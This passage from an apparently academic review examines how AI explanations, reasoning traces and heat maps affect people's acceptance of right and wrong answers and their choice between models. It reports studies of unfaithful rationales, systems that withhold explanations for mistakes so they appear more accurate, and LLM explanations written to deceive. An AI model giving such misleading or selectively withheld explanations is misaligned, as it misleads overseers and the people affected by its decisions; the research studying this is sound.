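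This example also shows why the 29% figure is easy to overstate. The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but the model might still have reached the same answer. A reader who chose the restatement would still have understood the arithmetic. People may therefore learn a good deal from a trace, such as where a calculation goes wrong, without being able to infer how each sentence influenced what the model wrote next.

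Accuracy also differed by model, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3. A score below chance suggests that readers followed a misleading pattern rather than guessing at random. But there were so few questions per model that the choice of questions may explain part of the gap.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) supports the general finding with a different method. The method blocks a model's access to one step and measures how the word probabilities in a later step change. The measured links did not match the relations the wording suggests, such as one step drawing a conclusion from another.

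Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer instead. They let a model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point in a trace and calculated the share of runs that reached the original answer. They called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed this share by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry problem, two steps raise the possibility of an error in much the same words. One did not change the share, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point, increased it from about 52% to 94%.

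The readers in this study were language models, which had to find the consequential steps from the text alone. Without training on the task, even the best one scored far below what was possible given the noise in the measurements. After training, they reached about half the achievable score on traces that ended in wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in right ones. The text of a correct solution therefore probably contains little information about which steps are important, though people might notice things that these models missed. The traces came from small models, mostly one with 1.7 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for frontier systems.

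Du and colleagues also gave a model 100 stories about everyday conflicts and asked it whether the narrator was in the wrong. Its reasoning traces contained at least one consequential step 58% of the time when it had no hint about the answer, but only 15% of the time when it had one. Both sets of traces contained step-by-step reasoning, so a reader could easily have assumed that the steps mattered equally in both.

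In *ReTrace*, Felder and Miller (2025) found that people understood traces more accurately and with less effort from interactive diagrams than from raw text. This would help someone check an argument, but a diagram built from a trace's text can't show influences that the text leaves out.

### Reading too much into faithful explanations

Readers can also draw false conclusions from an entirely faithful explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) avoided invented rationales in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* by using models simple enough to inspect completely. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation, and for each one asked about information the explanation gave and something it left open.

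The explanation formats that were easiest to understand, such as feature-importance charts, also led to the most false inferences. People who made these false inferences were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation was inconclusive.

In the loan example, the bank might tell Boris that the model would have approved him if he had owed 2,000 euros less. This can be true even if the model relied mostly on his postcode. If Boris concludes that debt was the main reason, he is inferring something the bank didn't tell him.

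Visual explanations have similar problems. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, reports that people don't always recognise when an image classifier has relied on something it shouldn't have, such as a caption in the picture. A faithful visual explanation therefore helps an overseer only if the overseer can interpret it.

### How candour can cost a model trust

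Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, had GPT-3.5 write rationales for another model's answers to multiple-choice questions. For 250 correct answers, crowdworkers compared GPT-3.5's rationale with one written by a person, and preferred GPT-3.5's 67.2% of the time. The paper gives 37.8% for the human version, so the shares total more than 100% and the exact margin is uncertain. The workers found GPT-3.5's rationales more informative and better at ruling out the other options, but more repetitive. Neither rationale described how the answering model worked, so the workers were choosing between two plausible texts, and their choices are not evidence about faithfulness.

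In a smaller study, Mishra and colleagues looked at what happens when the model makes mistakes. Twenty-two people at an industrial research lab answered 15 questions each, and after each question they saw the model's answer and a rationale defending it. The model was right 66% of the time for half of the people and 90% for the rest. The study calls these rationales faithful because they always support the model's answer, right or wrong, a much looser meaning than usual. People who saw the less accurate model had less confidence in the rationales and a worse impression of them, even on questions where they agreed with the model.

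Lower trust in a less accurate model is sensible. The study also had no group that saw the wrong answers without rationales, so it can't separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of the wrong answers themselves.

The proposed remedy puts candour at a disadvantage. A second model answers each question five times, and if its most common answer differs from the first model's, the user gets a stock rationale or none. This check caught 58% of the wrong answers on one dataset and 71% on another. It changes only the rationale, so the first model makes as many mistakes as before.

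Suppose the bank compares two loan systems that use the same model, which gets 34 of every 100 decisions wrong. One system explains every decision. The other gives no explanation for 71% of the mistakes, so the overseer reads only about ten explanations for wrong decisions instead of 34. An overseer who judges the systems by their explanations will prefer the second, although both make the same decisions. The same overseer will also prefer a system that cites income to one that openly gives the reason "Refused because of postcode".

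Mishra and colleagues warn that withholding bad rationales could make a system falsely appear highly accurate, and they connect this to *fairwashing* (misleading users into trusting biased or incorrect models). The bank could protect itself by counting wrong decisions directly and treating a missing explanation as a warning sign.

### Failing to see faithfulness and preferring something else

Most participants in these experiments had no way to find out which rationales were faithful. We therefore can't conclude from their choices that they preferred plausible rationales to faithful ones, or tell how much they cared about faithfulness.

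A fair test would offer people a faithful rationale and a more plausible but unfaithful one, and tell them which was which. The bank could show an overseer the income sentence, the postcode sentence and the result of changing Anna's postcode. If the overseer still favoured the model that cited income, that would be evidence of a real preference for plausibility. None of the studies above did this, though one experiment on model choice came closer by giving experts a faithfulness score. Even such a score could mislead them, because the results of faithfulness measures can vary across tasks and models, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

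The two problems need different remedies. If people can't tell which rationales are faithful, test results could improve their choices. If they like a reassuring reason even when they know it is false, test results won't be enough, and the bank may have to keep rationales out of the decision altogether. The best evidence so far, from Levy and colleagues, suggests that people can't tell, since they did little better than chance when asked what had influenced the text. Until overseers get information from outside the rationale, however, either problem may affect their choices in much the same way, because they can judge only plausibility by reading, not faithfulness.

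## How explanations change people's acceptance of right and wrong answers

Even an unfaithful explanation is useful if it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This is easier to test than faithfulness because researchers know which answers are right. They show some people an answer alone and others an answer with an explanation, then compare how often each group accepts right answers (H) and wrong answers (F). The explanations in these experiments usually made people accept more answers, but results differ on whether people mainly accepted more right answers or more wrong ones.

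### Hard exam problems with five kinds of support

Palod and colleagues asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had learned enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an explanation, but most couldn't have solved the problems themselves. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned three dollars plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

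Five groups of 25 people saw answers from DeepSeek-R1. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, a post-hoc explanation in which DeepSeek-V3 argued that the answer was right, or a text in which DeepSeek-V3 argued both for and against the answer. In the table below, d′ and c are calculated from the two acceptance rates with the formulas given earlier.

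| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Post-hoc arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Post-hoc arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

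Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. They conclude that only the two-sided text improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The figures support only part of this. The one-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But people who read the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw the answer alone, and they accepted right answers much more often. They told right answers from wrong ones about as well, measured by d′, as people who read two-sided arguments. The two groups differed more clearly in response bias. People accepted 64.5% of the answers when they read the trace and 57.3% when they read both sides, although only half the answers were right. A bank that loses far more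 from a wrong approval than from a wrong refusal might therefore prefer the two-sided text for checking approvals, even though it does not make loan officers better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Every kind of explanation helped by this measure, since false trust was 47.3% among people who saw no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups.

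The study is too small to rank the explanations, since each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements. The false acceptance rate was 11 points higher with one-sided arguments than with two-sided ones, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. Each estimate of d′ has a standard error of about 0.18. Even the largest improvement, from 0.16 without an explanation to 0.57 with a trace, is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference.

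### Which explanations seemed helpful

After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided explanations scored far higher than R1's own traces, even though DeepSeek-V3 wrote those explanations from the problem and R1's answer alone, with no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

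People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Their impression of the trace may have been slightly informative, since the reported figures imply that about 55% of the answers whose traces they found helpful were right, compared with 44% of the rest. But people relied on it far more than this difference justified. They judged 55.8% of the answers correctly when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they didn't.

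What people already knew also mattered. Before seeing the model's answer, they said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Those who said they knew it judged 80.0% of answers correctly without an explanation, 79.2% with a summary and 76.9% with one-sided arguments, but only 63.6% with the trace and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. Those who said they couldn't solve it judged 46.7% correctly without an explanation, 51.2% with one-sided arguments, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 58.9% with the trace. Explanations seem to have been most useful to people who couldn't solve the problem themselves, although the study was small and some of these groups made few judgements.

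### Catching a model's mistakes

Accepting an explanation could stop people from looking for mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using visual puzzles in which the solver works out a pattern and chooses the missing panel. Twenty-seven master's students first chose a panel on their own. They then saw an AI's answer, followed by an explanation in the form of either text or a heat map, and could change their choice after each.

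Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but seeing its explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

A second experiment with these puzzles compared several kinds of support in groups of 20 students. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. When it was wrong, students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected its answer and chose the right panel 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's stated probability for each panel. Cohen, Feng and Bloch wrote in an earlier abstract that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from AI errors. But the revised paper reports that the differences between the kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055) and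 describes the advantage of probabilities as a pattern in this sample.

The more cautious conclusion is right, for reasons beyond the p-value. The written explanations came from Claude, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle. Cohen and colleagues also picked the puzzles for each group separately, so that the AI would make exactly four errors. One group's errors may therefore have been easier to spot than the other's. Overall accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% with every kind of AI support, including the AI's answer alone, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

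Explanations looked much better in a third experiment, with 80 students and questions from the American law school admission test. The AI, this time ChatGPT-5, again answered six out of ten questions correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
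| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and caught more errors than any other group. They were the only group to do better than the model did alone. The gain in overall accuracy is large enough to be convincing. The gain in errors caught is less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for both measures, probably a copying mistake.

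Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT-5 was prompted to explain every answer option and how it related to the argument, whereas for the visual puzzles Claude explained only the option it chose. Students who read about all the options could compare them, and might notice that another option's description fitted the question better than the AI's choice. The two experiments also used different models and different students, so they can't show which of these differences mattered.

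A larger experiment found that explanations increased people's agreement with the AI but not their accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people make 20 predictions each. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some also read GPT-4o's explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

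People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .03). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44), although relying more on a model that is usually right should improve it. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions had risen at least as much as agreement with right ones, which may be why. Agreement with wrong predictions rose even though participants found out after each decision whether they had been right.

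People followed the extremely persuasive explanations less often than the neutral ones, and took longer to decide when they saw them. Marusich and colleagues think participants may not have found these explanations convincing, and found exaggerated and manipulative language when they analyzed the text. A developer who wants people to accept a model's answers may therefore do better with a neutral explanation than with one that is obviously trying to persuade.

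### Length and confident wording

Long explanations can make an answer seem more reliable even when the extra text doesn't help readers judge it. In Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), 301 people read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right. One part of the study used the models' default explanations, and the other used nine versions that combined three levels of certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

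People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reasons. But the longer explanations did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference between the two.

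The models' default explanations gave scores of 0.59 to 0.60. Under the assumptions described earlier, this corresponds to a d′ between 0.3 and 0.4, within the range Palod and colleagues' participants achieved. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers gave scores of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be right, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

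People thought an answer was much more likely to be correct when the model wrote that it was sure than when it wrote that it was not. In the experiment, this wording had no fixed relation to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a model that expresses doubt when its internal probability is low. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

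When comparing two loan models, the bank should therefore ignore how confident they sound unless it knows their confidence reflects their accuracy. A model that always sounds certain will seem more reliable than an equally accurate one that expresses doubt in difficult cases, although the second would be more useful to a loan officer.

The participants had little knowledge of the subjects themselves. When they answered the multiple-choice questions after reading GPT-3.5's response, they got 51% right, while GPT-3.5 got 52%. Length may matter less when people know the subject. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found that an argument's word count had almost no relation to how far it moved people's ratings of answers to common-sense questions. However, they did not deliberately vary length, whereas Steyvers and colleagues compared responses of about nine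 words with explanations more than ten times as long.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palta and colleagues used common-sense questions from two sets, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. For each of 100 questions, they took the right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. People then rated how plausible the answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments.

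One question was about where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and its argument against it was that many people share theirs. Neither argument added facts about the person in the question.

| Argument shown | Social questions: right answer | Social questions: wrong answer | General questions: right answer | General questions: wrong answer |
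|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised their plausibility ratings by nearly half a point, but arguments for right answers made them seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary, so when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers wonder whether it is obvious. Arguments against an answer had a stronger effect, lowering the ratings of right answers by more than a point.

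All three kinds of argument narrowed the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers. On the social questions, the gap was 1.77 points without arguments, 1.03 with an argument for the answer and 0.97 with arguments on both sides. On the general questions, it was 1.94 without arguments, 1.05 with an argument for the answer and 1.46 with arguments on both sides. There is no sign that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the smaller gap doesn't prove that people became worse at it, because the spread of the ratings may have changed too.

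This makes it harder to generalise from Palod and colleagues' better result with two-sided arguments. Their participants faced exam problems that most of them couldn't solve, so almost any relevant information might help. Palta and colleagues' raters already had good intuitions about the questions, so a fluent argument could only confirm what they knew or lead them away from a sound judgement. Experienced and new loan officers may likewise need different kinds of support.

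### Contradictions and sources

Readers can sometimes catch a wrong answer because its explanation contradicts it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with responses from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each response included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations after telling it which answer to defend.

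One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would put just under half in Brazil. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't (p = .002).

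The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so those questions may also have been easier. But several participants wrote that they noticed the problem with the Brazilian figures, which suggests that the contradictions themselves made a difference. Even so, more than two thirds of responses to self-contradictory explanations agreed with the wrong answer.

The main comparison shows how explanations and sources affected acceptance differently.

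| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more likely. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and the small improvement in d′ could easily be due to chance. Sources made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones without making them more willing to accept answers in general. When an explanation accompanied the sources, people again accepted more wrong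 answers.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to click. The researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant. Links to irrelevant or invented pages might instead make a wrong answer look more credible.

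People thought responses with only an explanation justified the answer better than responses with only sources, rating them 5.5 and about 4.2 out of 7 on average. Explanations without sources scored almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52) or wrong (5.51). A company that used these ratings to choose between the two versions of Theta would have picked the one with only explanations, which led to more errors on these questions.

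### Explanations written to deceive

The explanations in most of these experiments came from models trying to solve a problem or defend a given answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written to support a false conclusion. In the study, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also read explanations by GPT-3, which the researchers had filtered for quality.

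The 2024 preprint of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, reports that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the harm therefore came from the label, but the explanation added substantially to it.

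Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many people had already rated the headlines roughly correctly, so honest explanations would have had little to correct, while deceptive ones could move ratings much further. The researchers did not preregister the comparison of deceptive and honest explanations.

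People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the reasons in a deceptive explanation did not support its conclusion. This flaw, like the contradictions in Theta's explanations, is one that readers can find in the text itself. They have no such clue when an explanation is logically valid but rests on a false claim. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were slightly more persuasive to people who said they knew more about the topic. GPT-3 is a very old model, and current models can write explanations with fewer obvious flaws.

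In a newer study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued with people in conversation. The models succeeded in 82% of first conversations when they argued for the true answer and 60% when they argued for a false one. In the final conversations, these rates were 81% and 78%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. About half of the models' conversations contained false statements or faulty reasoning.

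People were much more confident in their own answers at the start of the first conversations (90 on average) than at the start of the final ones (47). The true answer also had a larger advantage among people who started out more confident. The first and final conversations may have differed in other ways, but plausibly people need some view of their own to resist a good argument for a wrong answer. A loan officer who has handled many cases like Boris's may notice that the reasons for refusing him are weak, while a new colleague might find them almost as convincing as the reasons for approving him.

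## Experiments in which people choose a model by its explanations

When a bank picks the worse of two loan models, the mistake affects every applicant, while a loan officer who accepts a bad refusal affects only one. Few experiments have asked people to choose between models, and most of those used classifiers explained by highlighted words or image regions, not language models that write out their reasons.

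### When the better model also has the more sensible reasons

The best-known experiment is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It used two classifiers, trained on messages from old internet discussion groups, that decide whether a text is about Christianity or atheism. Accidental features of these messages often indicate the topic. For example, the word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are about atheism. The original classifier could use such words. For the other, the researchers removed many of them from the training messages by hand.

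| Classifier | Accuracy on messages from the same groups | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the usual test, which uses messages from the same groups, would have chosen the worse classifier.

The participants were crowdworkers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw up to six documents with both classifiers' explanations side by side. Each explanation showed up to six important words, coloured by the category they counted towards. Participants then chose the classifier they thought would perform better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people each, combining two ways of finding the important words with two ways of picking the documents. One way of finding the words was LIME, which the paper introduced. LIME makes many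 small changes to a document, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

Most people picked the better classifier in every version of the experiment. They did best with LIME and with documents chosen to cover many of the words the classifiers relied on.

This was a success because the explanations exposed a problem that the usual test had missed. They were probably fairly faithful too, since LIME found more than 90% of the important features when Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on classifiers simple enough to check. But the better classifier relied on words about religion, while the worse one relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", so someone who simply preferred the more sensible-looking words would have chosen correctly without thinking about accuracy. Because the better classifier also had the more plausible explanations, the experiment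 can't show whether people chose by plausibility or correctness.

A smaller study in the same paper has this limitation too. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in front of snow. It learned to answer "wolf" whenever the background was snowy. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, eight of them right, and ten students trusted the classifier. After all 27 saw which parts of each photo it relied on, three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

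The explanations gave the students good reason to distrust a classifier that had seemed fairly accurate. But snow is an obviously bad reason to call an animal a wolf. If the classifier had instead relied on a coat colour that happened to distinguish the wolves in the 20 photos, it might have been just as unreliable, but the explanation would have highlighted the animal rather than the snow.

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people who weren't AI experts to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers, whose real accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. All three gave the same answers on the five images shown, so people had only the explanations to go by. The researchers wanted to test whether people understood the explanations, so they deliberately picked images on which the more accurate classifiers had the more plausible explanations.

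Participants made their choices twice. In between, one group discussed an explanation with a chatbot the researchers had trained for this purpose, one talked to an ordinary chatbot, and one reread the material alone. The table shows how often the trained-chatbot group and the rereading group chose correctly with each of four methods for marking important parts of an image. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

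| Method | Trained chatbot: before | Trained chatbot: after | Reading alone: before | Reading alone: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% | 52% | 36% | 32% |
| Grad-CAM | 80% | 92% | 80% | 84% |
| Integrated gradients | 20% | 44% | 20% | 24% |
| SHAP | 48% | 80% | 44% | 48% |

Each percentage was based on only five people, but the chatbot group improved more with every method. Their trust in the explanations also rose. What they learned could mislead them elsewhere, though, because they practised on images where a reasonable explanation reliably indicated an accurate model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable explanations don't always reflect how a classifier works.

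### Belief bias and closer contests

Belief bias, which psychologists have long studied, could explain the crowdworkers' success. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes instead of by its logic. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, illustrate it with the argument that all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly. A second version replaces birds with cats. Both arguments are valid because their conclusions follow from their premises, but people call the one about birds invalid more often because they know that birds fly.

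Someone who reads a model's explanation can take the same shortcut by asking whether they would have picked the highlighted words themselves, instead of working out what those words reveal about the model. González and colleagues point out that belief bias is stronger under time pressure and with neutral subject matter. Both are common in these experiments, because crowdworkers earn more per hour if they hurry and many of the texts come from Wikipedia.

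To make this shortcut less useful, they varied how much worse the weaker model was. Their models answered questions by selecting words from a passage. A middling model scored about 20 points lower than the strong model on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answers. An absurd model selected the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared.

Forty-eight crowdworkers judged 30 questions each. For every question, they saw the ten words that had supposedly influenced each of two models most, and chose the model they thought would perform better. Some saw words picked by *gradients*, which measure how much a model's output changes in response to a tiny change in each word. Others saw words picked by *integrated gradients*, which add up these gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

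| Models compared | Correct choices with gradients | Correct choices with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and absurd | 89% | 95% |
| Strong and middling | 85% | 52% |

Both methods worked well when one model was absurd, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. When the models were more closely matched, people who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The 33-point gap between the methods in this comparison is probably not due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because each figure comes from about a dozen people and the significance test averaged their answers by question.

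After each choice, participants described how the worse model would fail. In the closer contest, half of the comments from people who saw integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. The experiment didn't measure the faithfulness of either method, and the paper leaves open the possibility that integrated gradients were more faithful. In that case, the more faithful explanations would have led to worse choices because they looked like nonsense to participants.

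A simple calculation shows how belief bias could produce such results. Suppose a person picks the model with the more sensible-looking explanation with probability f, and otherwise picks the other one. Suppose also that the better model has the more sensible-looking explanation in a share q of cases. The chance of a correct choice is then:

P = fq + (1 − f)(1 − q)

If q is 100%, as it nearly was for the two text classifiers, P equals f, so a person who follows plausibility 95% of the time will choose correctly 95% of the time without knowing anything about accuracy. If q is 50%, P is 50% however often the person follows plausibility. If q is 30%, the same person chooses correctly only 32% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

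The results for integrated gradients fit a person who follows plausibility 95% of the time, if q was 100% in the contest with the absurd model and about 52% in the closer one. The researchers didn't measure how sensible the highlights looked, so other explanations are possible. But a high success rate when q is close to 100% is weak evidence that people can choose well when q is lower.

A second experiment with the strong and absurd models shows belief bias more directly. In it, 123 crowdworkers predicted which words a model would select, and saw the model's answer after each question so they could learn how it behaved. Without explanations, they apparently kept expecting the absurd model to answer sensibly, since their predictions matched the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time.

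Explanations helped participants a great deal. They predicted the absurd model's answers 69% of the time with plain gradients and 58% with integrated gradients. For the strong model, integrated gradients did better, at 84% compared with 79% for plain gradients. A company that tested the two methods only on a good model might therefore choose the method less useful for recognising a bad one.

### Heat maps that made little difference

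*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) included a group that chose without explanations, which the choice experiments with text classifiers and question-answering models lacked. Participants had some experience with machine learning and compared two models meant to detect trains and buses in photos. One was trained on correctly labelled photos, and the other on photos of cars, vans and trucks labelled as trains or buses, so the second model in effect detected cars.

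Everyone first studied 32 example photos with each model's prediction and confidence, then answered 15 questions. In three of them, they chose which model they would deploy at a station if the company wanted to minimise a certain kind of error. In the other twelve, they chose which model was more likely to be right about a particular photo.

The group that saw no heat maps answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. The other groups saw heat maps from SmoothGrad or GradCAM, two widely used methods, or an "oracle" heat map that the researchers drew. The difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated the right answer. Some people saw heat maps only with the examples, while others also saw them with the questions.

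| Heat map | Shown with examples only | Shown with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these results differed significantly from 67.8%. The drop to 48.9% came closest to significance, with p = 0.010 against a threshold of 0.0083 after correction for six comparisons.

The evidence that SmoothGrad did harm is probably even weaker than this borderline result suggests. Only 42 people took part, about six in each of seven groups. The paper's error margins match a calculation that treats all 90 answers from each group as independent. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. SmoothGrad also had the highest score in the table when people saw it only with the examples.

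People disagreed about what the heat maps showed. Of those who saw SmoothGrad throughout, one wrote that model A treated more pixels as important, while another wrote that model B did.

The oracle maps were informative but not faithful. The researchers drew them from each model's predictions by a fixed rule, which highlighted a vehicle whenever the model predicted a train or bus, regardless of what the model had based its prediction on. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map, which marks punctuation whenever a model is wrong, works the same way. A person who worked out the rule behind the oracle maps could have answered every question about a photo correctly, but those who saw the maps with the questions still got about a quarter of their answers wrong.

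The oracle maps did seem to help people describe the models. In these small groups, 41.7% of people who saw the maps (about five out of twelve) mentioned how the models reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no heat maps (about one out of six). Understanding a model better may not lead to better choices if people don't realise which of its behaviours matter.

One participant without heat maps calculated each model's error rate from the examples. By that count, the correctly trained model was right about 25 of the 32 photos and the car detector about 17, which was enough to identify the better model overall without any explanation.

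### Approving a model with an unfaithful explanation

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues told people how faithful each explanation supposedly was. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. The classifiers were meant to distinguish male from female monarch butterflies, monarchs from similar-looking viceroys, and pneumonia from pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays.

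Participants judged four models for each task, one image per model. Each model came with a heat map and an "F-score" between 0 and 1, which the researchers had described as a measure of faithfulness. The score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Separately, the heat map marked either the part of the image an expert would look at or an irrelevant part. The models did not exist, and the researchers had drawn the heat maps in Adobe Illustrator. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

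A sensible heat map should lose most of its value when the F-score is very low. The table shows how much each change raised the average recommendation on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The students had received a short lesson on telling male and female butterflies apart, but the doctors hadn't.

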